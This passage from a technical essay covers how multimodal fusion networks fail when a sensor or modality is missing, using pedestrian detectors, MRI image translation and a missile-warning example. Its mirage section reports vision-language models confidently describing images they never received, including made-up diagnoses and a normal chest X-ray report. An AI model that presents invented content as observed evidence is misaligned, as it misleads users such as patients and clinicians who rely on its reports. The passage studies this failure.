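The scores fell by 43.6, 28.3 and 14.2 percent. The 14.2 percent drop, on memes, understates the loss because guessing scores 50 on that scale. The model's advantage over guessing fell from about 20 points to 10. On films and food, the model trained on both modalities still had text for 30 percent of the examples, but it did worse than a model that had never received any text.

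In another test, the jointly trained film model scored 35.0 with no text, higher than its 31.2 with some text. Extra text seems unlikely to lower the score, so one of the two figures may be wrong. The food result doesn't have this problem.

The team also varied the layer at which the transformer first combines the two modalities. With most of the text missing, combining them late was better on the food dataset (69.1 against 65.9), combining them early was better on the memes dataset (60.2 against 57.8), and the choice of layer made almost no difference on the films dataset. An engineer therefore can't protect a fusion network just by combining its inputs at a standard layer.

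### People without a thermal signature

The tests closest to infrared missile warning use thermal cameras, which record the infrared radiation that warm objects give off. Engineers pair them with colour cameras so that a detector can find pedestrians by day and by night, because a colour camera may record almost nothing at night, while people stand out in thermal images at any hour.

In *Causal Mode Multiplexer*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024) examined what detectors learn from paired colour and thermal images. They classified the images in three widely used datasets, KAIST, CVC-14 and FLIR. People generally appeared in both images by day and mainly in the thermal one by night. None of the datasets included scenes in which something hid a person from the thermal camera but not the colour camera. Since nearly every person in the training data had a thermal signature, Kim and colleagues suspected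 that detectors had learned to treat the lack of one as proof that nobody was there.

To test this, they collected 1,000 image pairs of people who were visible in colour but hidden from the thermal camera. In 737 of them, the people stood behind a glass window, which blocks thermal radiation. In the other 263, people in heat-insulating clothing, such as firefighters' gear, appeared next to others in ordinary clothes. They then used the new images to test detectors trained on the three existing datasets.

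The detectors missed most of the hidden people. Three fused detectors trained on FLIR had an average precision of 75.9 to 84.7 on FLIR's own test images, but only 5.3 to 13.2 on the new images. Four detectors trained on KAIST scored 3.6 to 37.0 on the new images.

The new images also show scenes unlike those in the training data, which could account for some of the drop. Eight volunteers posed within 15 metres of the camera, some of them indoors, whereas the training images mostly show roads. To show that the hidden people were detectable, Kim and colleagues built a modified detector and trained it on the same three datasets. After training on KAIST, it scored 70.4 on the new images, compared with 21.7 for the detector it was based on. After training on FLIR, it scored 57.1, compared with 12.2. The colour images therefore contained enough information to find many of the people that the ordinary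 detectors missed.

The modified detector has a classifier for the fused data and one for each camera. When the colour and thermal classifiers agree, it uses the combined score. When they disagree, it estimates the score from the thermal image alone and subtracts it from the combined score. Making that subtraction for every image at test time would find more of the hidden people than an ordinary detector does, but it would raise the miss rate on the normal KAIST images from 8.7 to 27.3 percent. Training produces a reliance on the thermal image because that is the right strategy for scenes like those in the training data.

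The thermal camera in these tests was working, so a modality mask would have marked it as present. Such a mask would also have marked the Soviet radars as present in the first minutes of the 1983 alarm.

Reliance on thermal images also causes false alarms. *MSCoTDet* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same laboratory, notes that detectors often mistake trees and fire hydrants for pedestrians because their thermal signatures are similar.

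More recent tests removed the thermal image entirely. In *Learning A Robust RGB-Thermal Detector for Extreme Modality Imbalance*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced the contrast of one image in each pair to zero, leaving a uniform field. They then measured the percentage of pedestrians each detector missed in the KAIST test images, averaged over several settings of its alarm threshold.

| Detector | Both images | No thermal image | No thermal image, daytime only | No colour image |
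|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPFM | 6.6 | 46.7 | 30.7 | 17.8 |
| CMPD | 8.2 | 53.5 | 41.6 | 35.9 |
| YOLOX-RGBT | 15.5 | 64.6 | 53.5 | 23.6 |
| Adapted VFNet | 28.2 | 98.3 | 97.6 | 48.9 |
| Adapted SSD | 48.4 | 100 | 100 | 48.4 |

Some of the loss at night is unavoidable because the colour images are dark. In daylight, pedestrians are usually visible in colour, but the detectors still missed 31 to 100 percent of them. Tian and colleagues did not include a detector trained on colour images alone, so their results don't show how many of these pedestrians such a detector would have found.

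The last row is the most extreme case. Adapted SSD, an ordinary colour-image detector that the team had converted to take both inputs, missed the same share of people with and without colour images, to two decimal places. It had apparently learned not to use the colour images, and without the thermal image it detected nobody. Tian and colleagues describe these conversions as makeshift, and SSD performed badly even with both images, so this result is weak evidence about well-built detectors. But an operator who saw only its output could not have known that the colour camera made no difference.

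Tian and colleagues also tested a module that estimates the quality of each image in each area and gives the better image more weight. In a detector trained only on good images, adding the module raised the miss rate with the thermal image missing from 64.6 to 70.7 percent, probably because the training data included no bad images. A detector with the same module that had also trained on degraded images had a miss rate of 31.4 percent.

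### Worse than one sensor alone

These losses have two possible causes. A missing sensor removes useful information, and no network can avoid the resulting loss of accuracy. Training on both sensors may also have left the network less able to use the remaining one. An engineer could have avoided this second loss by training a separate network on the remaining sensor alone.

*Perception Beyond the Visible*, Mohan's (2026) summary of his research on robot vision, reports that in driving, fusing a corrupted sensor can give worse results than using one good sensor alone. Mohan finds that sensor failures and calibration drift can lower scores by 5 to 16 points out of 100 in leading systems that label every part of a street scene. His own system, which estimates how reliable the camera features are and gives doubtful ones less weight, lost 1.2 points under sensor failures, compared with about 5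 for a strong rival.

Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, published in October, measure the two losses separately. They used images and text instead of sensor data, with nine model designs and three tasks, which makes 27 combinations. For each combination they compared three results:

- the model trained and tested on both text and images
- the same design trained and tested on text alone, with an empty input in place of the image
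- the model trained on both but tested without images.

The difference between the first two results shows how much the images helped, and the difference between the last two shows how much joint training hurt performance. The table gives F1 scores for four of the 27 combinations. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The last two columns give the two differences.

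| Task and design | Both | Text-only model | Joint model, no image | Lost information | Damage from joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the picture support the sentence? (cross-attention) | 86.6 | 81.9 | 66.4 | 4.8 | 15.5 |
| Does the picture support the sentence? (lists joined end to end) | 86.2 | 81.8 | 73.0 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Chest X-rays with text (lists joined end to end) | 86.4 | 81.9 | 80.7 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
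| Hateful memes (lists joined end to end) | 69.5 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

In cross-attention, the layers for one modality select and mix items from the other. In the first row, joint training accounted for three-quarters of the loss and the missing image for a quarter. The jointly trained model did worse without images than the text-only model in all 27 combinations, but many of the differences are tiny, and some are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The total loss averaged 4.7 points and ranged from 0.08 to 20.3. Designs in which the two modalities interact more tended to lose more.

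With both modalities present, the joint model still did better than the text-only model in 26 of the 27 combinations. Extra modalities lower accuracy when one of them goes missing after the network has trained only on complete data.

### How joint training produces the error

A simple calculation shows how training comes to favour one sensor. Suppose a pedestrian detector adds a thermal part and a colour part to get its score for "person", and the score for "no person" is fixed at zero. For an image with a person in it, let p be the probability the network gives to "person". The strength of the correction that training sends back to each part is

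1 − p

At the start of training, p is about 0.5, so both parts receive a correction of 0.5. People are easier to pick out in the thermal images, so the thermal part improves faster. Once it alone adds 4.6 to the score, p reaches 0.99 and the correction to both parts falls to 0.01. The colour part then learns fifty times more slowly from this image, even if it is still poor at finding people. Images that show a person only in colour would force it to improve, but the three pedestrian datasets had none.

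A weak colour part does not by itself explain why a fused network can do worse than a network trained on one sensor. The network must also treat the missing input as evidence. In the pedestrian datasets, areas with no warm shape almost never contained a person, so the network learned that a blank thermal area means "no person". A blank area therefore lowers the combined score, even where the colour image shows a person. When the thermal camera fails and the software substitutes a uniform image, every area is blank, and the network responds as if a working camera had found nobody.

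The text-only model of Sui and colleagues had the same layers as the joint model and received the same empty image input. However, it received that input throughout training, so it learned to make predictions from the text alone. The joint model had never received an empty image before the test.

Sui and colleagues also looked for the damage inside the networks. A layer's weights make it respond more strongly to some input patterns than to others. For each design, they found the patterns each layer responded to most strongly in the joint model and in the text-only model, and measured the angle between the two sets. An angle of zero means that both layers respond most strongly to the same patterns. Training with images changed these patterns much more in some layers than in others. In the cross-attention model from the first row of the table, the angle was about 16 degrees for one layer that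 mixes text with image data, and at most 2 degrees for the final layer.

Across the 27 combinations, a larger angle went with a larger loss when the image was missing. The correlation was 0.91 after the team adjusted for differences in scale between families of models. To test whether the turned layers cause the loss, the team took one layer of the joint model and turned its main input patterns part of the way back towards those of the text-only model, without retraining. In the cross-attention model, this raised the score without images from 66.4 to 74.4, which recovers about half of the loss from joint training. The score with both inputs fell by 0.1.

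The edit gained only 0.01 points on BLIP-2, a larger vision-language model. Sui and colleagues suggest that the dependence on images is more spread out in such models, so correcting a single layer isn't enough. Training the cross-attention model from scratch on complete and image-free examples recovered 13.6 points, more than the edit did, but lost 0.9 points when both inputs were present.

### A lost radar counted as silence

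The same error can occur in the example of the infrared satellites and the radar. If the radar fails for reasons unrelated to an attack and the software records a zero, a network trained only on data from working sensors treats the zero as a working radar that detected nothing. After an infrared alarm, it outputs a 0.1 percent probability of attack when the correct probability is 1 percent.

An infrared-only network would have given the right answer, so the fused network fails the benchmark's minimum standard. When an attack makes the loss more likely, the right answer is 17 percent, but the fused network outputs 0.1 percent.

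In the example, a better radar makes this error larger when the software records the radar's loss as silence. The radar detects 90 percent of attacks. If it detected 99 percent, its silence would be stronger evidence against an attack, and a correct network would multiply the odds of attack by about 0.01. After an infrared alarm with the radar lost, the network would output a 0.01 percent probability of attack, a hundredth of the right answer. If the radar detected only half of all attacks, the network would output 0.5 percent.

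A stale frame can cause the opposite error. If the radar's last frame before it failed contained a false track and the software keeps repeating that frame, the network outputs 91 percent instead of 1 percent after the next infrared alarm.

An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the first error, because the top-ranked answer is "no attack" whether the estimate is 0.1, 1 or 17 percent. The difference matters only if people act on the probability itself. With an alert threshold of 0.5 percent, for example, a correct network would alert senior officers to an infrared alarm while the radar was down, but a network that treats the lost radar as silent would not.

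A developer who compared the two networks on years of real infrared alarms would find that the one with the silence error scored better. All of those alarms were false, because no attack has ever happened. For a false alarm with the radar down, the training error is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to there being no attack. This error is about 0.001 if the network estimates a 0.1 percent chance of attack, and about 0.010 if it gives the correct estimate of 1 percent. Only simulated attacks, run with the radar switched off, would reveal the faulty network's error.

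## Networks that fill in the absent input

When a thermal camera breaks, engineers can estimate what it would have recorded, which is less crude than substituting a blank image. Statisticians call this imputation. In explicit imputation, a purpose-built model called a generator produces the missing data or the list of numbers that an encoder would have computed from them. In implicit imputation, a network that was not designed to estimate missing data receives no image, yet its output is consistent with one particular image it might have received.

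Engineers can inspect a generator's output and label it as an estimate. If a fusion model fills in the missing input implicitly, there is no separate output to inspect, so people have to infer what it filled in from its predictions.

### Generated scans with false tumours

The hallucination network of 2016, an early design for explicitly filling in a missing input, learned from pairs of colour and depth images. It was trained to reproduce, from the colour image, the list of numbers that another encoder had computed from the matching depth image. A colour camera alone could then supply both inputs of a fusion network. SMIL, a method from 2021, builds the missing list as a weighted mix of typical lists from complete examples. Other methods generate the whole missing image.

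Medical researchers have measured the errors in such images. FLAIR and T1 are two types of MRI scan that show the same brain tissue with different contrast. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained networks to turn FLAIR images into T1 images and checked whether the conversion preserved tumours. They used 1,700 synthetic brain images, half of them with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. They trained 33 networks, one for each combination of three training methods and eleven shares of T1 training images with tumours, from 0 to 100 percent.

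Two of the methods are adversarial. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real T1 images from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator cannot tell from real ones. If no real T1 image in the training data contains a tumour, the discriminator can identify any image with a tumour as generated, so the generator learns to remove tumours.

The effect was largest for CycleGAN, an adversarial method that does not need FLAIR and T1 images of the same brain. A separate classifier labelled more of its converted images as showing a tumour as the share of tumours in its T1 training images rose. At the extremes, CycleGAN removed tumours from diseased brains and added them to healthy ones. An adversarial method trained on matched pairs gave steadier classifications, but the accuracy of its images still changed with the share of tumours. The third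 method, which had no discriminator, only minimised the difference between each generated pixel and the real one. It showed the least bias and failed clearly only when its training data included no tumours.

Cohen and colleagues call their most extreme example a caricature, and their classifier was right only 80 percent of the time. The experiment shows how the error arises, but not how often it would mislead a doctor. They advise doctors not to use such images for diagnosis until someone can verify the conversion.

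Later work found the same weakness. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of generated cancer images, reports that training on matched pairs was more stable but probably still produced some false features. It also describes how CycleGAN can pass its own safeguard, which requires a second network to be able to convert each generated image back into the original. The generator learned to hide features of the original in the generated image, so a converted scan can look healthy and still convert back into a scan with a tumour.

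### Answers about images that nobody supplied

Implicit imputation is easiest to see in vision-language models, which take text and images as input and answer in text. In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues tested what these models do when a question refers to an image that was not provided. They define a mirage as an answer that describes the absent image without expressing doubt.

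The test has 200 questions about images in 20 categories, including X-rays, circuit diagrams, handwriting and satellite views. The researchers sent the models only the text of each question, such as which fracture is visible in an X-ray. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave mirages, meaning answers that did neither, more than 60 percent of the time on average.

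The models often gave precise answers about images they had not received. Asked about the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 reported kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro, asked to estimate the size of a crowd in a missing image, answered ninety-eight people.

Testers often tell these models to rely on the visual evidence, because this improves scores when an image is present. With that instruction and no image, most of the models gave mirages 90 to 100 percent of the time. Asadi and colleagues also found fewer mirages in the companies' consumer applications than in their developer APIs. When they added a line stating that the message had one attachment, the rates became similar. Like a modality mask stuck at 1, the line marks the image as present when none has arrived.

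Gemini 3 Pro was told that an image was attached when none was, and was asked for a diagnosis from a skin mole, an ECG, a brain scan, a chest X-ray or a tissue slide. Each request was run 200 times. "Normal" and a refusal or empty answer were among the most frequent individual outcomes, but the diseases together outnumbered them. Heart attack, melanoma and other cancers were among the most common diagnoses. This result comes from one model, and asking for a final diagnosis may itself make the model more likely to name a disease.

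Mirages can also contain reassuring findings. When GPT-5 was asked about abnormal findings in a chest X-ray it never received, it wrote a full report in the standard format and concluded that there was no acute problem.

### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six well-known sets of questions about images and videos, with and without the visual input. Without it, the models kept on average 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy. For every model and question set, accuracy without the visual input was larger than the gain from adding it.

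Guessing explains part of this. One of the six sets consists of yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would get about half of them right. A model that scores 80 percent with images would keep 62 percent of that accuracy by guessing at random.

The rest comes from clues in the wording and from regularities in how people write such questions. To show how strong these are, the team trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On questions it had not trained on, it outscored every leading vision-language model and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. A high score on those questions is therefore not evidence that a model used the X-rays.

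GPT-5.1 received only the question in one run. In another, it also received instructions saying that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess. It was less accurate with the added instructions on all three question sets tested. On the set that covers 30 academic subjects, its accuracy was lower with those instructions in 23 subjects, higher in 5 and the same in 2.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model has two modes, one that uses hidden patterns in the questions and one that is more cautious. They did not examine the network's internals, so this is a conjecture. The notice might also lower accuracy just by adding an unusual instruction. Either way, the answers got worse even though the notice gave no information about the image's content. Benchmark accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles a missing input, because a model that does not acknowledge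 the gap can score higher.

### Later models

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models in June, including some newer than those in the March study. They paired each question with its proper image, an image from the same field, an image from another field, and a black image. The question had a valid answer only with its proper image. They reported mirages as a share of all cases, so the rate could not exceed 75 percent. The table converts their figures into the share of invalid cases that a model answered anyway.

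| Model | Plain question | Model first asked to classify the image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |

The newer models still answered most invalid questions unless the prompt made them check the image first. The table cannot show whether mirages have become more or less common since March, because two-thirds of the invalid cases contained a real but unsuitable image.

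The figures for plain questions are probably too high because they come from an automatic judge that checks only whether the text expresses uncertainty. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) had people check a similar judge. For one small model, the judge found mirages in 74 percent of invalid cases, while human reviewers found them in 39 percent. The judge often counted answers as mirages when they described the unsuitable image or pointed out that it was unrelated. However, the judge and the reviewers agreed well on black images, which are the closest of these cases to a lost sensor.

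Ahmed and colleagues also tested ten open-weight base models, using a stricter judge that received captions of the images. The models gave mirages in 45 to 88 percent of invalid cases. In one family, the rate fell from 45 percent for the smallest model to 28 percent for the largest.

### Why training permits it

Ahmed and colleagues published an explanation in October 2026 that starts from the usual training error, −log p. Call the answer A, the question Q and the image V. The lowest average error a model can reach with the image is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty that remains about the answer once both are known. A model that ignores the image can do no better than H(A | Q). The difference is

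H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information the image adds about the answer when the question is known, and it is the entire penalty for ignoring the image.

Suppose a model must say whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and the X-ray always makes the answer clear. If half of the training examples have a fracture, a model that ignores the X-rays has an average error of 0.69, compared with zero for a model that uses them. The difference falls to 0.33 if 90 percent have a fracture, and to 0.06 if 99 percent do. The easier the answer is to predict from the question alone, the less training favours the model that uses the X-rays. The text part has also already been trained extensively on text alone, so it reduces the error early and leaves little correction for the image part. The thermal part of a pedestrian detector limits the training of the colour part in a similar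 way.

How much an image helps varies greatly between question sets. Ahmed and colleagues ran five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on real questions with and without the images. The table shows the five models' average results on six of the ten question sets.

| Questions about | Right without image | Right with image | Gave an answer without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope images | 57% | 60% | 86% |
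| Medical cases | 41% | 43% | 80% |
| Chest X-rays, multiple choice | 61% | 74% | 75% |
| Chest images, yes-or-no and open questions | 31% | 67% | 48% |
| Infographics | 34% | 88% | 61% |
| Scanned documents | 12% | 89% | 39% |

For medical cases, the images added only about one point before rounding, and the models answered four-fifths of the questions without them. For scanned documents, the images added 77 points, and the models more often declined or returned nothing without them. This fits the explanation, but the evidence is weak because the questions that models answered without images were mostly multiple-choice, and the relation nearly disappeared among multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.5 also returned empty answers to 79 percent of the questions when given no images, which lowers the last column.

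The penalty shows why a model may learn to ignore images, but not what it will do when there is none. Every training example has a suitable image, so the average error doesn't depend on the model's output for a missing one. That output could take any value without changing the training score. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model then averages over the images that its training data make likely for such a question, and that one image dominates the average:

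p(a | q, no image) = Σᵥ p(a | q, v) × p(v | q) ≈ p(a | q, v*)

Here p(v | q) is the weight given to each possible image and v* is the most likely one. If the weights are right, the sum is exactly the correct answer given the question alone, as in multiple imputation. The error comes from the last step, which replaces the whole range of images with one. The explanation also accounts for the alarming diagnoses, because people tend to collect and publish scans that show an abnormality.

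Two hundred runs of the same request produced a range of diagnoses, so the model seems to fill in a different plausible image each time instead of always the most likely one. A user who reads only one answer still gets a description of one possible image as though it were the real one.

An experiment by Ahmed and colleagues seems to support their account. They trained a small model further, using only questions with suitable images, and its mirage rate rose from 45 to 96 percent. On black images it reached 100 percent. However, the correct answers in that training were usually a word or two long, so the model also learned to answer briefly. Instructing the original model to answer directly, without further training, raised its rate to 90 percent. Much of the rise may therefore come from short answers that leave no room for a caveat. Training on cases where the right response is to decline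 lowered the rate in every model they tried.

It is less clear what happens inside the network. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues argue in *Mirage Probes* (2026) that two processes produce mirages. In one, the model answers from the wording of the question alone. In the other, it builds a false image in its internal activations and answers from that.

To look for traces of this, they reworded each image question four times and asked it with and without the image. They labelled an answer a likely mirage if the model gave nearly the same answer without the image, and a genuine use of the image if the model said it needed the image when it was missing. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish the two using the network's internal numbers. In one model, a probe was right 75 percent of the time on radiology questions, against 50 percent for guessing. A probe that compared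 two matched answers reached 97 percent on those questions, but only 71 percent on medical exam questions with long descriptions.

The traces show that the two kinds of answer differ inside the network, most strongly where the wording offers few clues, but do not show that the network contains a false image. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that two separate processes are involved, but they have not tested this by altering the network.

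### Why a generated signal cannot confirm

Suppose a radar fails and a generator produces a radar signal from the infrared data. Let A be whether an attack is under way, X the infrared data and Z the generated signal. The generator computes Z from X, perhaps with some random numbers. Once X is fixed, whether there is an attack makes no difference to Z:

P(Z | X, A) = P(Z | X)

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of an attack after both signals:

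P(A | X, Z) = P(A | X) × P(Z | X, A) / P(Z | X) = P(A | X)

The fraction equals 1, so the generated signal does not change the probability obtained from the infrared data. This holds for any generator, however realistic its output, and for any value of Z. It is an instance of the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing data cannot increase the information it holds about something else.

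The proof also covers implicit imputation. If the radar input is missing, the network's layers compute only from the infrared data and weights fixed during training, so no layer can contain radar evidence about the current attack.

In the worked example, the probability of an attack is 1 percent after an infrared alarm and 91 percent if a real radar track follows. If developers trained the generator on simulated attacks and test launches, in which a radar track follows almost every plume, it would produce a track after every infrared alarm, real or false, just as the scan converter trained only on tumours added tumours to healthy brains. If the fusion network then treats the generated track as real, it multiplies the odds by 1,000 a second time and reports 91 percent when the correct probability is still 1 percent.

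Nearly all infrared alarms in the example are false, yet the network would report a 91 percent probability of attack after every one.

Other generators would produce different errors:

| Generated radar signal after an infrared alarm | Estimate if the network counts it as real | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Always a track | 91% | 1% |
| Always silence | 0.1% | 1% |
| A track about once in 100 alarms, at random | 91% or 0.1% | 1% |
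| Many random signals, with the estimates averaged | 1% | 1% |

A generator trained on real alarms, nearly all of them false, would behave as in the second row. The third row describes a perfect generator, which produces tracks exactly as often as a real radar would after such alarms. Any single signal from it still leads the network to a wrong figure. Only averaging over many signals gives the right one, which the infrared data already supported.

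Dual phenomenology relies on the fact that two types of sensor seldom fail together. In the example, both raise a false alarm in fewer than one period in a million. If a generator always adds a radar track, the two sensors appear to agree whenever the infrared alone is wrong, which happens in about one period in 1,100. One night in 1983, Soviet satellites reported five missiles because of sunlight reflected off clouds, and such a generator would have added five matching radar tracks.

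Networks with a generator sometimes do better than networks that use one sensor alone. This is consistent with the proof, because the theorem limits the information in the data, and a real network extracts only part of that information. A colour image, for example, contains clues about depth, such as shading and the size of familiar objects, and training a network to predict depth can teach it to use clues it would otherwise have missed. Similarly, a better reading of the infrared data could improve the estimate by moving it away from 1 percent in either direction, but it could never amount to a second report.

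The proof also assumes that the generator receives only the infrared data. If it also received tracks from another country's radar, its output could contain new evidence about an attack, which would come from that radar. If attackers tend to destroy radars first, losing a radar itself changes the odds of an attack, whether or not anyone generates substitute data.

### From image questions to sensors

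The proof applies to missile warning without any experiment, because it depends only on the generator's input. The measured rates carry over much less, because a question about an X-ray implies that there is an X-ray, while an infrared plume does not imply that there is radar data. The infrared data do resemble the question in one respect, since they make some radar readings more likely than others.

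A vision-language model can also write that the image is missing, and the mirage rate measures how often it fails to do so. A network that can output only "launch" or "no launch" has no way to report a missing input, so its mirage rate would be 100%.

The skew towards alarming diagnoses is the least safe finding to apply to other systems, because it reflects the scans that the models were trained on. The pedestrian detectors had the opposite bias and missed people who were there, so a warning network could be biased in either direction.

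The loss-function argument applies to any network trained on −log p. In the worked example, a network that ignores the radar has an average error only about 0.00005 higher than the best network that uses both sensors, because almost every period is quiet. Training on realistic data would therefore do little to make a network use the radar. A network that ignored the radar would be right when the radar failed, but it would also report a 1 percent chance of attack when both sensors detected one. Developers would probably correct this by adding many simulated attacks to the training data. A track would then follow an infrared alarm far more often in training than in reality, so a generator trained on the same data would learn to produce tracks.

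### What imputation does well

Imputation is useful when a later step needs data in a certain form. PET scanners detect radiation from a tracer inside the patient, and the body absorbs some of it on the way out. A CT scan shows how dense the tissue is, so software can use it to correct for the absorption. *MedGAN* (2018) describes a generator that produces a CT scan from the PET scan for this purpose. The correction needs a reasonable map of tissue and detailed bone structure, but nobody has to treat the generated scan as independent evidence about a tumour. Cohen and colleagues also do not object to using generated images as extra training data for other models.

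When radar input is missing, a plausible substitute keeps the combining layer within the range of inputs it was trained on, so the network need not produce an arbitrary result. Averaging over many substitutes gives the correct estimate when the radar is missing for reasons unrelated to what it would have measured. Because the substitutes are generated from the infrared input, the software has to label each one as generated and not treat it as confirmation, or it will count the infrared evidence twice.

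Imputation works best over short gaps in a sensor's own data. If a radar tracks a warhead for a minute and then loses power, software can predict the warhead's path because a coasting object moves predictably. The prediction is based on real radar echoes and stays useful until the object could have manoeuvred or the errors have grown too large. But the predicted positions add no new evidence, so a display that listed them as new radar reports would wrongly suggest that radar had confirmed them.

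## Confidence after a sensor is lost

The wording of a mirage does not distinguish it from a description of a real image. When a fusion network outputs probabilities instead of text, a drop in confidence could still reveal the loss of a sensor. If confidence fell from 95 to 60 percent when the radar failed, an officer would know that the estimate now rested on less evidence. In experiments, however, confidence often stays the same or even rises, although a rise does not always mean that the network is faulty.

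### How often confidence rises

Ma and colleagues apply their rule, that losing a modality should never raise confidence, to any set of modalities S and any smaller set T taken from it:

Conf(T) ≤ Conf(S)

where Conf is the network's confidence. To measure how often a network breaks the rule, they start with every modality present, drop one at random and compare the confidence before and after. They then drop another, and continue until one modality is left. The result is the share of comparisons in which confidence rose. The measure needs only the network's outputs, because it never compares them with the right answers.

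Ma and colleagues tested two networks designed for incomplete data. CPM-Nets classifies from whatever inputs are available. MIWAE first fills in missing inputs with a generative model, so when an input is removed, its confidence depends partly on imputed data. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which confidence rose after an input was removed, with and without a training penalty they propose as a remedy.

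| Data | Types of input | CPM-Nets | CPM-Nets with penalty | MIWAE | MIWAE with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 2 | 23 | 13 | 39 | 8 |
| Faces | 3 | 39 | 15 | 21 | 14 |
| Handwritten digits | 6 | 18 | 3 | 34 | 30 |
| Birds | 2 | 3 | 2 | 23 | 20 |
| Animals | 2 | 44 | 29 | 13 | 9 |

The penalty adds max(0, Conf(T) − Conf(S)) to the training error, so it applies only when confidence rises after an input is removed. Ma and colleagues also tried penalising the plain difference, but this drove confidence on incomplete inputs close to zero. Some of the smaller reductions in the table, such as those for birds, are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

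Most of these inputs are not separate sensors. The animal dataset, for example, pairs the outputs of two image-recognition networks, and the digit dataset has six kinds of features. A third network, MMTM, came closer to sensor fusion because it classified scenes from colour and depth images. MMTM cannot run with an input missing, so the experiment added strong noise to an input instead of removing it. Confidence then rose in 58 percent of comparisons on one dataset and 57 percent on another, and the penalty lowered these figures to 47 and 53 percent.

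The noise makes those results harder to interpret. A noisy input is degraded, not missing, and the network receives no signal to ignore it. If the network treats the noise as evidence for some answer, its confidence can rise for a reason that would not apply to a missing input.

### Why a correct estimate can break the rule

Ma and colleagues base the rule on a theorem that a set of modalities contains at least as much information about the right answer as any smaller set taken from it. The theorem is sound, but it measures information as an average over all the cases that could occur, and the rule applies to every single case. The average supports only a weaker result. Let x be the input that remains, z the input that someone removes, and k one of the possible answers. For a correct estimate,

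maxₖ P(k | x) = maxₖ E[P(k | x, z)] ≤ E[maxₖ P(k | x, z)]

where E is the average over the values that z is likely to take given x. The left side is the confidence without z, and the right side is the average confidence with it. The inequality holds because choosing the best answer separately for each z gives at least as high an average probability as keeping one answer throughout.

The rule fails in a case from the worked example, where losing the radar track takes a perfect reasoner from 91 percent sure of an attack to 99 percent sure that there is none.

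Removing the radar raises this reasoner's confidence whenever the radar had reported a track, about one period in 1,100. The measure would therefore be only about 0.09 percent, but those are exactly the periods in which the radar's report mattered most.

A perfect reasoner can also break the rule that removing an input should not raise confidence, and can do so in almost every case. Suppose a scan gives each of 1,000 patients a 60 percent chance of having a disease. A blood test then detects a marker found in 5 percent of sick patients and in no healthy ones. Of the 600 sick patients, 30 test positive, which makes their diagnosis certain. Of the 970 who test negative, 570 are sick, so their probability of disease falls to 58.8 percent. Removing the blood test would raise confidence from 58.8 to 60 percent for 97 percent of the patients, although both estimates are correct.

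Accuracy doesn't follow the rule in every case either. Li, Chen and Han (2025), in *SimMLM*, trained networks to outline brain tumours from up to four types of MRI scan, and counted how often a network outlined a patient's tumour better with fewer scans than with more. In their best network, this happened in 28 percent of comparisons for the tumour core, 7 percent for the part of the tumour that takes up contrast dye, and 4 percent for the whole tumour. Some of these cases probably reflect faults in the network, but even a perfect network would have some, because an extra scan can be misleading for a particular patient.

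### What the measure can show

A network can score well on the measure and still be badly wrong. A network that gave every answer 99 percent confidence would never break the rule, because its confidence would never change. A network that ignored the radar would also never break it in a test that removed only the radar.

The network that treats a lost radar as a silent one would get the same score on this measure as the perfect reasoner. If the radar had been silent, losing it doesn't change the network's input, so the network's confidence stays the same and the measure counts no rise. If the radar had reported a track, the network's confidence rises, as the perfect reasoner's does. But after an infrared alarm with the radar lost, the network outputs a 0.1 percent probability of attack, when the correct probability is 1 percent.

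Something like this may have happened in the experiments. CPM-Nets had its lowest rate, 3 percent, on the bird dataset, where it chose the right class out of ten 87 percent of the time. Its average error, −log p, was 2.05, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 13 percent for the right class, compared with 10 percent if the probability were spread evenly over all ten. A few extremely confident mistakes could produce the same average, but on the other four datasets the error was also not far below the value for an even spread. The network's confidence was therefore probably far too low, and the measure did not reflect this.

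A high rate of rule-breaking is stronger evidence of a fault when other measurements also indicate one. Ma and colleagues trained MMTM several times from different random starting points and found that the copies that relied more heavily on one modality also broke the rule more often. The correlations were 0.94 and 0.92 on the two datasets, although these tests also used noise instead of removing a modality. The penalty also made some networks more robust. It raised the accuracy of CPM-Nets from 71 to 81 percent on the bird data with heavy noise in one of the two inputs, but most of the gains on clean data were small.

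The penalty's effect on calibration is less clear. When Li and colleagues added it to their own tumour network, the expected calibration error fell from 3.3 to 3.2 percent for one tumour region and from 4.0 to 3.6 percent for another, and stayed at 3.9 percent for the third. When they calculated the error separately for each class, the penalty made it worse in two regions (13.4 to 14.8 percent and 11.0 to 11.6 percent) and slightly better in the third. They were comparing it with their own penalty, which did better on every figure, so they had some interest in the result.

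In the worked example, the perfect reasoner would incur a penalty of 0.99 − 0.91 = 0.08 after reports from both sensors. Training could remove this penalty by raising the probability of attack above 99 percent when both sensors report, or by lowering confidence in "no attack" after an infrared alarm alone, but either change would make a correct estimate wrong.

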